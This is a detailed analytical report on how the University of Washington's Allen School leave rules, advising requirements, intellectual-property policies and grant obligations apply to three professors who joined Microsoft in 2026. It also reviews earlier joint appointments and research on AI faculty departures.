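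The assumption that the professors had taken no earlier leave is more doubtful. All three came from Ai2, which the self-study names as covered by the exception, so they could have used up several years of leave before Microsoft hired them. For example, if Hajishirzi had been on leave at Ai2 for the two years before joining Microsoft, an 80 percent leave at Microsoft would run out in 2028.

Hajishirzi meets the rank requirement for a long leave. The self-study lists her as an assistant professor in September 2022, but the university has since promoted her.

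### Krishna's shorter options

Assistant professors can take extended leave only at 33 percent or less, and not in the year of their mandatory tenure review. Krishna, who was still an assistant professor in August 2026, can't take leave above 33 percent without a promotion.

He can still take a larger leave for the first two years, when the ordinary university rules apply. If he began an 80 percent leave in spring 2026, he could continue it until March 2028. He would then have to return unless he had tenure by then or the university made an exception for him. A 33 percent leave could last longer, but it would give him less than two days a week for Microsoft.

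The school also normally expects three years of full-time employment before a professor takes any leave to work with a company, although in exceptional cases it can approve a leave of up to 33 percent before then. The University of Washington's staffing list, *CSE Faculty Arrivals Departures*, shows that Krishna started in September 2022, a year after the school hired him. He reached three years in September 2025, six months before the move to Microsoft. He would meet the requirement if he was full-time throughout, but he was also directing a research team at Ai2 for at least part of that period. If he was on partial leave for that job, he might have fallen short.

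A large leave could also delay Krishna's tenure decision. The University of Washington's *Academic Personnel Leave Types and Procedures* (2021) gives assistant professors another year before their mandatory review if they take unpaid leave from more than half of the job for at least six months of an academic year. On a normal schedule of about six years, Krishna's review would fall in 2027–28. Leave in the spring quarter of 2026 alone would be too short to change that, but leave from more than half of his job through 2026–27 would move the review to 2028–29.

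The extension may no longer be automatic. Under the June 2026 rules, any extension that isn't for sick or parental leave needs the Provost's approval.

If the Provost approved one, Krishna would run out of ordinary leave in March 2028 and spend the following academic year back at the university full-time, when he would also be reviewed for tenure. He would have to show what he had achieved as a professor while spending most of his time at Microsoft. He could instead seek promotion early, since the school lets professors do so while on leave. If he became a tenured associate professor, he could then apply for the longer levels of leave.

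### Farhadi's years at Apple and Ai2

Farhadi's rank qualifies him for any level of leave, but his jobs at Apple from 2020 and at Ai2 from July 2023 may have used up most of the time he is allowed. His time at Ai2 would have counted too, because the exception covers work for nonprofits as well as companies. In 2022, the Allen School named Apple as one of the places where its faculty had arrangements beyond a day a week of consulting. Farhadi worked at Apple then, so he was probably one of those faculty.

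If he took leave of 51 percent or more from 2020 onwards, his four years would have run out in 2024, while he was running Ai2. To keep spending that much time away, he would have had to resign his professorship about two years before Microsoft hired him. He couldn't have restarted the four-year limit, because that requires three full-time years at the university, and his career since 2020 leaves no room for them.

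But GeekWire reported in March 2026 that he was keeping his faculty position, so he can't have been on majority leave the whole time unless the university made a further exception for him.

A better explanation is in the staffing list that gives Krishna's start date, which has the entry "Ali Farhadi to 50% (due to long-term engagement with AI2)." The list runs from newest to oldest and this entry is just above those for 2022–23, so it most likely belongs to 2023–24, Farhadi's first year as Ai2's chief executive.

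The words "to 50%" are much more likely to mean a permanent cut in his post than a half-time leave. The same list records retirements and a colleague's move to affiliate status, which are lasting changes. It also has a matching entry for Dieter Fox, who worked for Nvidia and, according to the self-study, had only one more year of 50 percent leave available after his current one. The exception offers a permanent half-time post to somebody in that position.

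If this reading is right, Farhadi didn't need leave to run Ai2, at least for half of his working week, because he had given up half of his professorship and the two-year limit didn't apply to that half. The change also suggests that he had already used much of his leave, since faculty usually exhaust it before they accept a permanent cut.

Even a half-time post would require Farhadi to work about two and a half days a week for the university, which is hard to combine with running a team that builds frontier models. He has probably taken leave from some or all of that half-time work. Under the ordinary rules, he could stay on leave until March 2028 and would then have to return to half-time work for a full academic year.

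It is unclear whether Farhadi could stay on leave beyond 2028. The Allen School's exception restarts the count of leave years only after three years of work at 100 percent, which a half-time professor can't do, and it has no separate provision for someone whose post is already reduced. Read literally, the rule would still count Farhadi's earlier years of leave, and he could already be at or past the limit. The school could also treat a half-time professor who works all of those hours as having fully returned, which would restart his count.

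He could have kept a post in other ways. If he was on leave for 50 percent or less from 2020 onwards, his six years would have run out only in 2026, at about the time he moved to Microsoft. But he would have had to do at least half of a professor's job while working at Apple and then running Ai2. The Provost could also have granted him a personal exception. Or he could have become a Distinguished Affiliate when he joined Microsoft, which a reporter might well describe as keeping a faculty position. The staffing list gives some evidence for a half-time post, but there is no similar evidence for any of these alternatives.

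The state's published pay figures would help show whether Farhadi has had a half-time post since 2023–24. If he has, his university pay for 2024 and 2025 should be no more than about half his full-time salary.

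## Students, grants and intellectual property under a split appointment

Colleagues can take over most of a professor's work during a leave, including lecture courses and committee seats. Doctoral students are harder to reassign because many chose the university to work with a particular professor. The Allen School's 2022 leave rules therefore require any leave, full or partial, to respect the commitments that the school and its faculty have made to graduate students.

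### The advising plan

A professor who wants six months or more of leave must give the school a written plan for each doctoral student and each postdoc (a researcher who has recently finished a doctorate). Each plan covers the student's stage in the programme, source of funding, any worries about progress, and how often the two will meet. The school emails a copy to the student, and the director and the graduate programme's staff also get copies. The professor must update the plan every year.

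The school expects professors on leave to be available to each student weekly, and suggests that an hour is enough for most. This expectation is the same however much leave a professor takes. A professor on 80 percent leave has about one day a week for the university, and hour-long meetings with eight students would fill it. Professors who can't meet weekly must arrange a secondary adviser who can, such as another faculty member in the same research group. They should also answer students' emails, ideally within 24 hours.

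Every six months, the school checks with both the student and the adviser that the plan is working. The graduate programme coordinator can recommend adding a co-adviser. The professor must hold the usual progress review with every student each May, even when on leave.

The six-monthly check depends on students being frank. A student may not want to complain about an adviser who writes their reference letters and could help them get a job at Microsoft. The coordinator also has little power, since the rules mention only a recommendation.

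The school's checklist refers to extended leave in its heading, but the school wants an advising plan from anyone who takes partial or full leave. If the three professors went on leave in the spring, each probably had to write one. If Farhadi has permanently given up half of his post, as the staffing list suggests, he isn't on leave from that half and would need a plan only for any leave from the other half.

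By 2024 the school was also giving an additional faculty adviser to students who worked with a professor as part of the professor's company job, according to UIDP. UIDP also reported that conflicts of commitment (clashes over time and attention) came up more often than disputes about intellectual property. That is plausible, since every student needs an adviser's time and few produce a valuable invention, though intellectual property disputes are harder to resolve by scheduling meetings.

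### Two employers with claims on one inventor

The University of Washington's *Inventions, Discoveries, and Copyright*, also called Executive Order 36, gives the university an ownership interest in inventions its employees make in the course of their university responsibilities or with more than incidental use of university resources. Professors must report these inventions to CoMotion, the university's technology transfer office, and assign them to the university, even if they never signed an agreement to do so.

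The rule is much harder to apply to someone who trains AI models for both employers than to a chemist who consults for a bank, because the AI researcher's idea could belong to either job.

Professors and students generally keep the copyright in what they write, including scholarly papers, unless a grant or special arrangement provides otherwise. The university applies the same copyright rules to software protected mainly by copyright, but it treats software as an invention when its commercial value depends on confidential transfer to a few users. The order's definitions mention software but not the trained weights of an AI model, which are often worth more than the code.

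The university has a financial reason to press its claims. Under the University of Washington's *Technology Transfer Administration, Revenue Distribution, and Disclosure*, CoMotion takes a 20 percent fee from licence income and recovers its costs. The inventor, the inventor's department and college, and the university's research funds then each get a third of what remains.

Company employment contracts usually claim inventions too. CoMotion's *Aligning your UW role with your startup founder role* warns that most of them are worded very broadly and can inadvertently cover university work. The university protects itself mainly with a short contract that professors sign once, which the University of Washington's *UW Patent Assignment Agreement (PAA)* (2018) reproduces and explains. By signing, a professor immediately assigns to the university every patentable invention made in the course of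 university employment. A promise to assign inventions later could let a company claim them first.

Professors have to sign this agreement if they expect to do original research or help make patentable inventions in an outside job. They declare whether they expect to do either on the University of Washington's Form 1460. Anyone hired to build frontier models would find it hard to rule out both, so the three professors very probably have signed agreements on file.

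CoMotion also recommends that the company's contract with the professor include a clause giving the professor's obligations to the university priority over any conflicting term. Those obligations include reporting all inventions made during the university employment, "regardless of where arising," which on its face would cover inventions made at Microsoft. A professor who founds a startup can write the clause into the contract, but one hired by Microsoft has to persuade the company's lawyers to accept it. The three professors' contracts are not public.

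### The Concurrent Engagement Agreement

The Allen School also has a Concurrent Engagement Agreement for dual appointments, which professors file with their leave request "where applicable." The school calls the agreement especially important when an outside employer requires professors to assign copyright or other intellectual property, and for deciding how they should advise students.

The self-study does not include the agreement's text. UIDP's *Sample Waiver Letter* (2021) shows what such a document can contain. The professor, the company and the university sign it. The university gives up any claim to what the professor creates for the company while working there or using its resources, and the company gives up its claim to what the professor creates for the university on the same terms. An attachment describes the professor's university position and research focus. The letter comes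 from UIDP's *Joint Faculty Employment Between Companies and Universities* (2020), which lists University of Washington arrangements with Facebook and Google as examples, though that doesn't show the university used this wording.

A letter like this works well when the two jobs are distinct. But if a professor writes code on campus, runs it on the company's computers and uses the results in both places, both waivers could apply to the same code, and each side could argue that the other had given up its rights.

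The sample letter also covers only what the professor creates. A student who works on the same project doesn't sign it and gets no promise from the company. Under the university's policy on outside work, supervisors should pay special attention to students' intellectual property when they review a professor's company job, but the policy leaves the details to them.

### One student's project, from idea to publication

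Suppose a third-year doctoral student wants to train a small model to recognise subtle movements in video. Her adviser spends three days a week at Microsoft working on similar models. She is a research assistant paid from his federal grant.

A professor's two jobs can conflict as early as the first weekly meeting with a student. If he suggests a training method he thought of at Microsoft, the company probably owns it and expects him to keep it secret. He may also know from Microsoft's experiments that the student's own plan won't work. Warning her could disclose a company secret, but if he says nothing she could waste months. Assigning patents to the right employer doesn't solve this problem. This conflict may be why the school links the Concurrent Engagement Agreement to advising.

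Her unpublished results could also be useful to Microsoft. University of Washington employees doing outside work may not transfer intellectual property in which the university may have an interest. CoMotion tells startup founders that they may share non-public research results with their company only under a licence, a confidentiality agreement or a similar contract. An adviser can follow that rule for files and code, but he will still know her results when he works at Microsoft.

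As she starts to build the model, the university gains a claim on it. Students at the University of Washington own their inventions unless one of five exceptions applies:

- they made the invention as part of a university job;
- they used research funds administered by the university, or made substantial use of its resources;
- they signed an agreement to assign it to the university;
- they took part in a sponsored project, or a sponsor or collaborator has a right to the invention or a licence to it;
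- they joined a research project directed by faculty and received non-public university information.

The student in this example meets at least the first two, so she would have to report an invention to CoMotion and assign it to the university. Most doctoral students in computer science are probably in a similar position.

She then needs computing power. Microsoft has no obvious claim to results she produces on the university's machines, but if her adviser arranges access to Microsoft's computers or data, the company can attach conditions about ownership and publication. This is likely to come up, because the Allen School lists access to company data and computing for professors and their students among the benefits of working with industry. A summer internship at Microsoft would make ownership clearer, because she would sign the company's contract, but she might need permission to put the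 work in her thesis.

Suppose the method works and her adviser contributed to the inventive step. The university would claim his share if he contributed as a professor, and Microsoft would claim it if he contributed as an employee. His leave percentage can't settle which role he was in, because he works for both in the same week and could have had the idea on a day off. The university's vice provost for innovation interprets the ownership rules, and a student or professor who disagrees can take the dispute to binding arbitration. Microsoft would not be bound by that procedure unless it had agreed to be.

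Finally, the student wants to publish her work. The university's policy is to undertake research only if the results can be published, although it can delay a paper or thesis for a limited time while CoMotion considers a patent. The patent agreement also lets her adviser publish his university inventions if the lead investigator and any co-creators consent and no other agreement forbids it. Such an agreement may well exist if the project used Microsoft's data or secrets. A delay would hurt the student more than her adviser, since she needs publications for her career and a competitor could publish first.

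CoMotion tells founders who sit on a student's supervisory committee to disclose their financial ties in writing to the committee's other members if the student's research involves the startup's technology. This advice makes equal sense for a Microsoft executive.

The student could avoid most of these problems by choosing a topic far from her adviser's company work, but she would lose much of the benefit the school hopes to get from the dual appointment.

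### The $152 million open-model project

Research grants raise a similar problem, because a professor promises a funder time and expertise for years ahead. The largest grant connected with the Microsoft hires is Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). Ai2 (2025) announced it seven months before the professors left. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. The project is meant to give scientists fully open models to study and adapt to their own data.

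The NSF award went to Ai2, not to the University of Washington. It is a cooperative agreement, under which the agency stays more closely involved than in an ordinary grant. A copy of the award record, NSF's *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science*, lists a term from August 2025 to July 2030 and $18.1 million obligated so far, about a quarter of NSF's total commitment.

Noah Smith has led the project as principal investigator since it began. He still held both jobs in September, according to *Professors Katharina Reinecke, Noah A. Smith on transparent and beneficial AI* (White, 2026). But both employers want the project's results to be public, so he has much less reason than the Microsoft hires to keep his work for one employer secret from the other.

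Hajishirzi is one of four co-principal investigators, with the others at the University of Hawai'i at Hilo, the University of New Hampshire and the University of New Mexico. She holds the role as a University of Washington professor, so she did not automatically lose it when she left Ai2.

A co-principal investigator's share of the project can be modest. The University of New Hampshire is getting a little over $500,000 for Samuel Carton to manage a community of scientists who use the models and to do his own research on new materials. The University of Washington's share is not public. Hajishirzi probably contributed more through her other job, co-leading the OLMo models at Ai2, and that job ended when she left. By May 2026, Iz Beltagy, a member of the original OLMo team, had returned to Ai2 as a research lead for the models, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026).

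### Whether Hajishirzi's role has changed

In late April 2026, about a month after the move, the project's team page, Ai2's *NSF OMAI*, still listed Hajishirzi as a co-principal investigator at the University of Washington. Her formal role had therefore probably not changed by then, although web pages are often out of date. Ai2's May 7 announcement included the university among the partner institutions but did not name her. There is no public sign that she has been replaced since late April, and no good evidence about how much time she now gives the project.

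NSF's Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide covers changes to a funded project and its investigators. Its chapter *Award Administration* requires NSF's approval before a project changes its objectives or scope. The guide's table of contents has separate entries for an investigator's long-term absence, change in time spent on the project, withdrawal and replacement. These entries cover co-principal investigators as well as the principal investigator. Under long-standing federal grant regulations, the usual thresholds for a principal investigator are an absence of more than three months or a 25 percent cut in time on the project.

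The organisation that received the award has to raise these changes with NSF. For OMAI, that is Ai2, which Hajishirzi left. A job at Microsoft does not by itself change her role in the project. If she had promised the project two weeks a year and still works them, there may be nothing to report.

According to *PAPPG 24-1 Supplement 1*, NSF postponed a new edition of its guide and kept the existing one in use with amendments. In June 2026 it proposed replacing the guide altogether, as the Society for Prevention Research (2026) noted in its comments on the draft. So the existing rules applied when Microsoft hired the three, but different rules may apply to a later change to the project.

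The subject of the grant may be a bigger problem than the hours, because an approved outside job must not fall within the scope of a professor's grants. OMAI exists because the best AI models are proprietary and most scientists can't study them, and Hajishirzi now works for a company that builds proprietary models. The university could distinguish the two jobs by purpose, since OMAI produces public infrastructure and Microsoft produces commercial products, but the technical work is much harder to separate.

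Krishna has the same difficulty with his new early-career grant. White mentioned one of the five winning projects concerns video-language models that can detect subtle differences in movement. That project is almost certainly Krishna's, because the other four winners work on systems, neuroscience, cryptography and quantum computing. The Superintelligence team also builds models that handle images, but it is not public whether Krishna works on them.

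The grant limits secrecy. For awards from January 22, 2026 onward, researchers must deposit papers in NSF's public archive on publication, without the old 12-month delay, according to the University of Maine's *National Science Foundation Policy Update (NSF PAPPG 24-1 Supplement 2)*. Krishna's award runs until May 2031, so if it has the programme's usual five-year term, it began after that date. The rule covers papers he publishes from the grant, but not his work for Microsoft.

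### Openness after the move

Ai2 has continued to release its work in full since the departures. On December 1, 2026, it published an AI agent that searches for sources and writes research reports. According to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, the release includes the model's weights, the method, the training software and the simulated search environments, so that other researchers can repeat the training.

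Ai2's argument for openness covers the exploratory work behind a model as well as the finished model. It estimated in May that this work takes up 82 percent of a training effort in some cases. If a company keeps it private, other labs may pay to repeat the company's failed experiments. Those failures are also some of the most useful things a professor can tell a student about.

GeekWire reported in August that Microsoft has contributed open-source AI tools but has not released its frontier models as open source. Farhadi told the site that the industry had changed since he ran Ai2, with more credible open models now coming from Western developers and businesses forming around them. That reasonably explains why an open Microsoft model might matter less than it once would have, but it doesn't help a university researcher who wants to examine the models Microsoft has built.

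Farhadi also said, when discussing how Microsoft protects its customers' secrets, that people used to think of intellectual property as data, but "we learned that IP is also how you work." This matters for dual appointments because university policy distinguishes general expertise, which a professor can share freely, from technology, which may be restricted. If a company treats its working methods as property, much of what a professor learns there may count as restricted technology.

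John Langford's November post about Microsoft AI was harsher. He criticised the division's focus on scale, which he said leaves staff to concentrate on collecting and refining data. He also wrote that after his group moved there, he could not get its innovations used, or even seriously considered. He left, and wrote that the group's other founding leaders had come to a similar conclusion. The group will take no interns in the coming year, so students have also lost a way into research at the company.

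This is one former insider's opinion, and he conceded that returns to scale are more predictable for a business than returns to research. He complained that the division didn't use research, but he did not claim that it banned publication. His group had released papers as recently as August, before the move. No public reply from Microsoft has come to light.

Farhadi had described the division's priorities differently in August, telling GeekWire that companies would compete on cost, reliability and specialisation rather than simply building bigger models. The two accounts are partly compatible, because specialising a model for a hospital or a bank takes a lot of the data work that Langford found unappealing. Neither man described the Superintelligence team's publishing rules.

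The work the three have published with university students since March would be a better test, but there is little evidence apart from Zhang's August thesis. Nobody seems to have counted their papers with students. A count for 2026 would be misleading anyway, because research takes months to write up and review, so many of the papers would describe work that began before the move. Papers from 2027 will be more informative, especially if they come with code and data.

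## Results of earlier joint appointments and faculty departures

By the time Microsoft hired Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna, the Allen School had been sharing professors with companies under its leave exception for about ten years, long enough to see how some of the arrangements turned out. Most of the favourable accounts come from the school itself. In its 2022 self-study, it cited Dieter Fox's work for Nvidia, Luke Zettlemoyer's for Facebook and Siddhartha Srinivasa's for Amazon as successes. The school was writing for its reviewers and probably picked its best cases, so other leaves may have gone less well.

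### Dieter Fox's planned return

Fox, a robotics researcher, joined the university in 2000. In 2017 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, asked him to start a robotics lab in the San Francisco Bay Area, but they eventually agreed on Seattle. Fox would take 80 percent leave for two years, then 50 percent leave for several more, then consult for Nvidia one day a week. Full-time professors can consult that much, so the plan was for him to come back.

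The lab opened in January 2019 in a university building a few blocks from the school (Allen School, 2019). By 2022 it employed 20 researchers with doctorates. Fox was then in his third year of half-time leave.

The university's staffing list suggests that Fox permanently gave up half of his post when that leave ended, rather than returning full-time. In July 2025 he left Nvidia to lead a new robotics team at Ai2, according to GeekWire's *Nvidia leader, UW prof Dieter Fox joins Allen Institute for AI*. He was to continue teaching at the university. He still heads the Ai2 team, judging by a current job advertisement, Ai2's *Lead Technical Program Manager, Robotics*, which describes plans for 2027.

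Nvidia gained a permanent lab next to the campus, and one of Fox's colleagues took it over when he left. The university kept a well-known roboticist, but probably for only half of the week.

### Zettlemoyer at Facebook and Srinivasa at Amazon

Zettlemoyer works on natural language processing and was leading a project at Ai2 when Facebook hired him in 2018. GeekWire reported that he expected to stay on as a part-time professor. He still held both jobs in September 2025, when the Allen School (2025) announced that two of his doctoral students had won a conference award for research they did with him at Meta (formerly Facebook). His job there led to a programme in which Meta pays for some students to spend a year or two working under two advisers, one from Meta and one from the university.

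His University of Washington homepage lists his former students' first jobs, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The same proportion became assistant professors in both periods: three of the seven who finished doctorates by 2018 and six of the 14 who finished from 2019 onwards. Five of the later 14 went to work for Facebook or Meta, compared with none of the earlier seven.

These are small numbers, and Zettlemoyer attracts strong students who might do well with little supervision. The list gives no sign that his second job hurt their academic careers, but it suggests that the job steered some of them towards his other employer. His homepage also says he taught an introductory AI course once in each academic year from 2022–23 to 2024–25. If he taught nothing else in those years, that was about a third of a full load.

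Srinivasa came to the university from Carnegie Mellon in 2017 and brought more than a dozen researchers with him. Amazon made him its director of robotics a year later, and GeekWire reported that he would divide his time between the company and the university. Under the school's 2022 rules, he would normally have had to work there full-time for three years before doing so.

In 2022 Srinivasa moved to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car subsidiary. GeekWire still described him as holding an endowed professorship. He left Cruise in 2025 and became a venture partner at Madrona, a Seattle investment firm. In its profile *Sidd Srinivasa*, Madrona describes him as a professor at the Allen School who has split his time between academia and industry since 2014. At least five students in his Personal Robotics Lab completed doctorates between 2023 and 2025, and one of them went to Cruise.

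The school says Srinivasa's job at Amazon made possible a research centre that the company and the university run together. The centre was still paying for robotics research in computer science and mechanical engineering in January 2025, according to the University of Washington's *2024-25 Amazon Fellows Faculty Research Awards* (2025). That was more than two years after he left Amazon. The company has its headquarters in Seattle and might have funded a centre without him, but having a professor inside the company probably helped.

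All three men have kept their professorships, so the policy has achieved the school's main goal. None of them seems to have returned to an ordinary full-time post. Zettlemoyer has been at the company for longer than the six years allowed for a half-time leave, so he has probably reduced his leave to one-third time or given up part of his post. The time limits have led people to take permanent part-time arrangements more than to return to full-time posts.

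### The school's account and the outside review

UIDP counted 19 of the school's professors in joint jobs in January 2024, with employers such as Google Cloud, Meta and Nvidia. If each spent half the week at a company, the school was missing the equivalent of about nine and a half of its 75 tenure-track faculty, or 13 percent. The count may not have included professors at nonprofits such as Ai2, so the total number with a second job may have been higher.

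No newer count of faculty on leave has turned up. Magdalena Balazinska's term as the school's director ended in August 2026, and her deputy, Dan Grossman, became interim director. GeekWire printed the emails they both sent to staff. Balazinska wrote that the school had hired 40 faculty during her nearly seven years as director, but neither she nor Grossman mentioned how many faculty were on leave.

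The most favourable assessment also comes from the UIDP article, in which Lazowska said there had been "no significant problems with any of these situations." He was the only person the article quoted, and the university is a member of UIDP.

The school expressed much more concern in its 2022 self-study. It named faculty leaves as the greatest problem for graduate students' success over the previous decade, especially in AI, computer vision and robotics. It admitted that "some students have suffered from insufficient advising" and that conflicts of interest occasionally arose between professors and the students they advised. Postdocs had also sometimes received too little attention, but the school still called the arrangements a net win.

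The admission deserves more weight than the praise, because the school was telling its reviewers something that reflected badly on it. But the school did not say how many students were affected, and a survey it had commissioned in 2019 found that the vast majority of doctoral students felt supported by their advisers. Both could be true, since a small group of badly served students would barely affect a schoolwide average. Finding them would require a survey that compared students whose advisers were on leave with everyone else.

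Four professors visited the school in October 2022 to review it for the university. Two came from other universities, and two, including the chair, were University of Washington professors from outside the school. They agreed in *Report from Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering Review* (Kurose, O’Donnell and colleagues, 2022) that joint appointments gave the school a competitive advantage, but warned that it is "neither possible nor advisable" to run a department with most of its faculty on partial leave.

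The reviewers' warning was mild. They put it in an appendix of additional suggestions, set no ceiling on leaves and recommended that the university wait ten years before the next review. They encouraged the school to keep its expectations high for people on leave. Some doctoral students told them that professors who were problematic advisers faced few consequences, but the reviewers didn't connect that complaint to company jobs.

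In *Allen School Response to 2022 Program Review Report*, Balazinska (2022) acknowledged the risks of partial leave and described the policy as an experiment. She wrote that the school now had a detailed scoring guide for the yearly review of each leave, covering teaching, advising, student funding, committee work and physical presence on campus. She also wrote that very few advisers were problematic. The dean of engineering, who has to approve extended leaves, didn't discuss them in a much longer response.

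This exchange makes Lazowska's later statement somewhat more believable, because the school had recognised the problem and tightened its procedures. But the school hasn't published results from its scoring guide, so outsiders can't tell whether students now get more of their advisers' time.

### What happens to students when AI professors leave

The best evidence from outside the school is a study of faculty departures at many universities. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, *Journal of Finance*, 2024) examines whether students start fewer AI companies after AI professors leave their university. An early version attracted press coverage in 2019, which the Allen School cited when it argued for longer leaves.

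The economists Gofman and Jin collected the career histories of AI professors by hand from LinkedIn and checked them against the affiliations on academic papers, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*. In their July 2022 manuscript, they counted 211 departures from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Of these professors, 149 went to companies and 62 founded their own.

They then used Crunchbase, a database of startups, to find 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and later founded AI companies. For each graduating year, they counted the AI professors the university had lost one to three years earlier and four to six years earlier. If professors' knowledge matters to founders, losses four to six years before graduation should do more harm, because many of the affected students would never have met the professors who left.

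They found that when tenured professors left four to six years before students graduated, a one-standard-deviation increase in departures went with nearly 5 percent fewer AI founders. An increase of that size is a typical difference across universities and years. Those who did found companies raised 20 percent less early funding, or about $1.66 million. Departures in the last three years before graduation and departures of professors without tenure had no significant effect. The declines were larger for students with master's degrees and doctorates, for the ten top-ranked computer science departments, and when the professor worked on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models.

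The effect on the number of founders is small in absolute terms, while the effect on funding is more substantial. The sample averages about two AI founders per university every three years, so a 5% drop means roughly one fewer founder in 30 years at an average university, though a leading department would lose more.

Professors don't leave at random, so something else could have caused both the departures and the drop in startups. Gofman and Jin tested several possibilities:

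- **A weak local economy.** This is unlikely, because 87 percent of the founders set up their companies in a different city from their university.
- **A university in general decline.** Departures of AI professors had no effect on students' startups in other areas of information technology.
- **Better students going elsewhere.** Universities that lost professors attracted as many doctoral students with prestigious AI fellowships as before.
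- **Professors taking their students with them.** In that case, departures just before graduation should have had the largest effect, and they had none.

The tests make a causal explanation more plausible, but comparing AI startups with other technology startups can't rule out that a university's AI group was already deteriorating. If it was, its professors might leave and its students might found fewer AI companies, while the rest of computer science carried on as normal. The timing is also less clear for doctoral students, who often take five or six years to finish. Many would have been on campus when a professor left four to six years before they graduated.

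The number of startups is also a narrow measure of what students lose. A graduate who takes a research job at Google instead of founding a company counts as a loss in this study, even if they learned just as much. The study doesn't measure whether students finished their degrees later or got less help with their research, which were the Allen School's worries.

### Research after a move to industry

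A workshop report, *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), described Gofman and Jin's early results and noted that the wider effects of departures, including those on research at the universities professors leave, were still unstudied. Later studies have mostly followed the researchers who move.

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (*AI and Society*, 2025) used a large public database of academic papers and found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved to a company. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* summarises a study that linked publications to US employment records for 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. Those who moved to industry published less and patented more.

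Companies keep some of their results secret, so researchers who publish less after joining one may be doing as much research as before. For a university this hardly matters, because its students and other scientists can't read unpublished work. The drop in influence is harder to interpret, because companies tend to recruit people after an unusually successful run of papers, and their next papers would probably attract less attention wherever they worked.

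*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) asked whether things would have gone differently if the researchers had stayed in academia. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) came closer to an answer in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*. Using data on 150,000 computer scientists, they compared authors who had papers accepted at a leading AI conference with similar researchers. Acceptance depends partly on luck, so this comparison can separate the effect of success from that of ability. They also found that papers at AI conferences predicted a move to a top technology company more strongly than a move to a university job, so the work that makes researchers attractive to universities makes them even more attractive to companies.

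### Applying these findings to partial leave

Gofman and Jin included "full or partial" departures in their count of 211, and their main results combine the two. A professor who took a half-time leave to run a company lab could therefore count as a departure. The Allen School used the research to argue that students suffer when professors leave, and said longer partial leaves would prevent this. That use of the research is weakened because the study counts at least some partial leaves among the harmful departures. Its main results can't show whether a half-time professor does half the damage of a full departure or much less.

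Half-time leave probably has a smaller effect. Professors on half-time leave still teach and advise, so students who arrive later can learn from them. They can also publish with those students, as Zettlemoyer does. Studies of people who moved to industry may not reflect this joint work well.

For individual students, however, partial leave can be worse than a resignation. If a professor resigns, the department has to find the students another adviser and can eventually hire someone new. But a student whose adviser is away four days a week may keep hoping for more attention and put off changing advisers. The adviser also has an employer with an interest in the student's work. The complaints in the school's self-study are about problems like these, which a study of startups would not measure.

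Unlike the professors who left in these studies, all three March 2026 hires already had second jobs at Ai2, so the university may have lost little or none of their time when they moved. The main change is that their other employer now has commercial secrets, and none of the studies compares a professor who works part-time for an open nonprofit with one who works part-time for a company. If the startup results applied to these hires, the moves by Farhadi and Hajishirzi would matter more than the move by Krishna, who probably doesn't have tenure yet. The effect would appear among students graduating from about 2030 to 2032.

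### Half a professor or none

Lazowska argues that half a faculty member is better than none. That is true if the professor would otherwise resign, but if the professor would have stayed full-time, the school loses half of that person's time. The policy's value therefore depends on how likely the professor was to leave without the joint appointment.

Considering working time alone, granting leave is better for the school only when the chance that the professor would otherwise resign is greater than the share of the job the professor wants to give up. For example, if the school grants a 50 percent leave, it keeps half of the professor's time. If it refuses and there is a 30 percent chance that the professor resigns, it keeps 70 percent on average, so refusing is better.

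Leave is harder to justify if the school can replace professors who resign. The last column of this table is based on a four-year leave and the assumption that the school could hire an equally good replacement two years after a resignation.

| Leave requested | Chance of resignation that justifies it, with no replacement | Chance that justifies it, with a replacement after two years |
|---|---|---|
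| 33% | Above 33% | Above 67% |
| 50% | Above 50% | None; at best the two choices are equal |
| 80% | Above 80% | None; refusing is always better |

This omits several arguments for leave. The school can spend the salary it saves on temporary teaching, students may get access to a company's computers, and a famous professor attracts applicants even when mostly absent. Top AI researchers are also hard to replace within two years. Still, the case for leave is much stronger for a professor who wants to be away a third of the week than for one who wants to be away most of it.

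Some AI professors are at risk of leaving. The study that the Becker Friedman Institute summarised found that the top 1 percent of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics. Schneier's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a model in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The Allen School, however, offers the longest leaves to senior faculty and limits assistant professors such as Krishna to a third.

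The school's three success stories give mixed support to the retention argument. Fox's supports it most, because Nvidia originally wanted him in California and the leave policy helped keep him in Seattle. Srinivasa combined university and company work before he arrived, so the policy may have helped the school recruit him. In 2025 he praised the university for letting faculty work with industry "while still maintaining and honoring their faculty position," according to GeekWire's *Robotics pioneer Siddhartha Srinivasa on the last mile problem*.

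Zettlemoyer's case suggests the opposite. Before joining Facebook, he turned down a job at Google, partly because he wanted to continue teaching. The Facebook job let him do that. If the university had refused him leave, he might well have turned Facebook down too and stayed in Seattle, dividing his time between the university and Ai2.

A generous leave policy can create some of the absences it is meant to limit, because professors who would never resign can accept a company's offer at little risk. The school could check for this by comparing how many AI professors resigned before and after the policy began, and over the same period in similar departments without such a policy. The self-study reported only that the school had lost several faculty to other universities over the previous decade. Allowing leave to work for a company does little to prevent those departures, which the school linked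 partly to its low salaries.

It isn't public whether Farhadi, Hajishirzi or Krishna would have resigned if the university had refused to let them also work for Microsoft. Farhadi's appointment is the hardest to justify by working time, because his Microsoft job probably leaves him very little time for the school. The school would have to value his occasional advising, his connections at Microsoft or the chance that he eventually returns full-time. Fox, Zettlemoyer and Srinivasa have had seven to nine years to return full-time, and apparently none has.

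## Academic researchers joining frontier labs in 2025 and 2026

The three professors joined Microsoft in a year when researchers at Stanford, Toronto and several other universities also took jobs at AI companies. The main surveys show few professors leaving and more new AI PhDs taking academic jobs, although news reports describe a growing loss of talent from universities. Dual appointments probably explain part of the difference, because a professor on leave is still on the faculty and doesn't count as a departure.

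### Where people with new AI doctorates go

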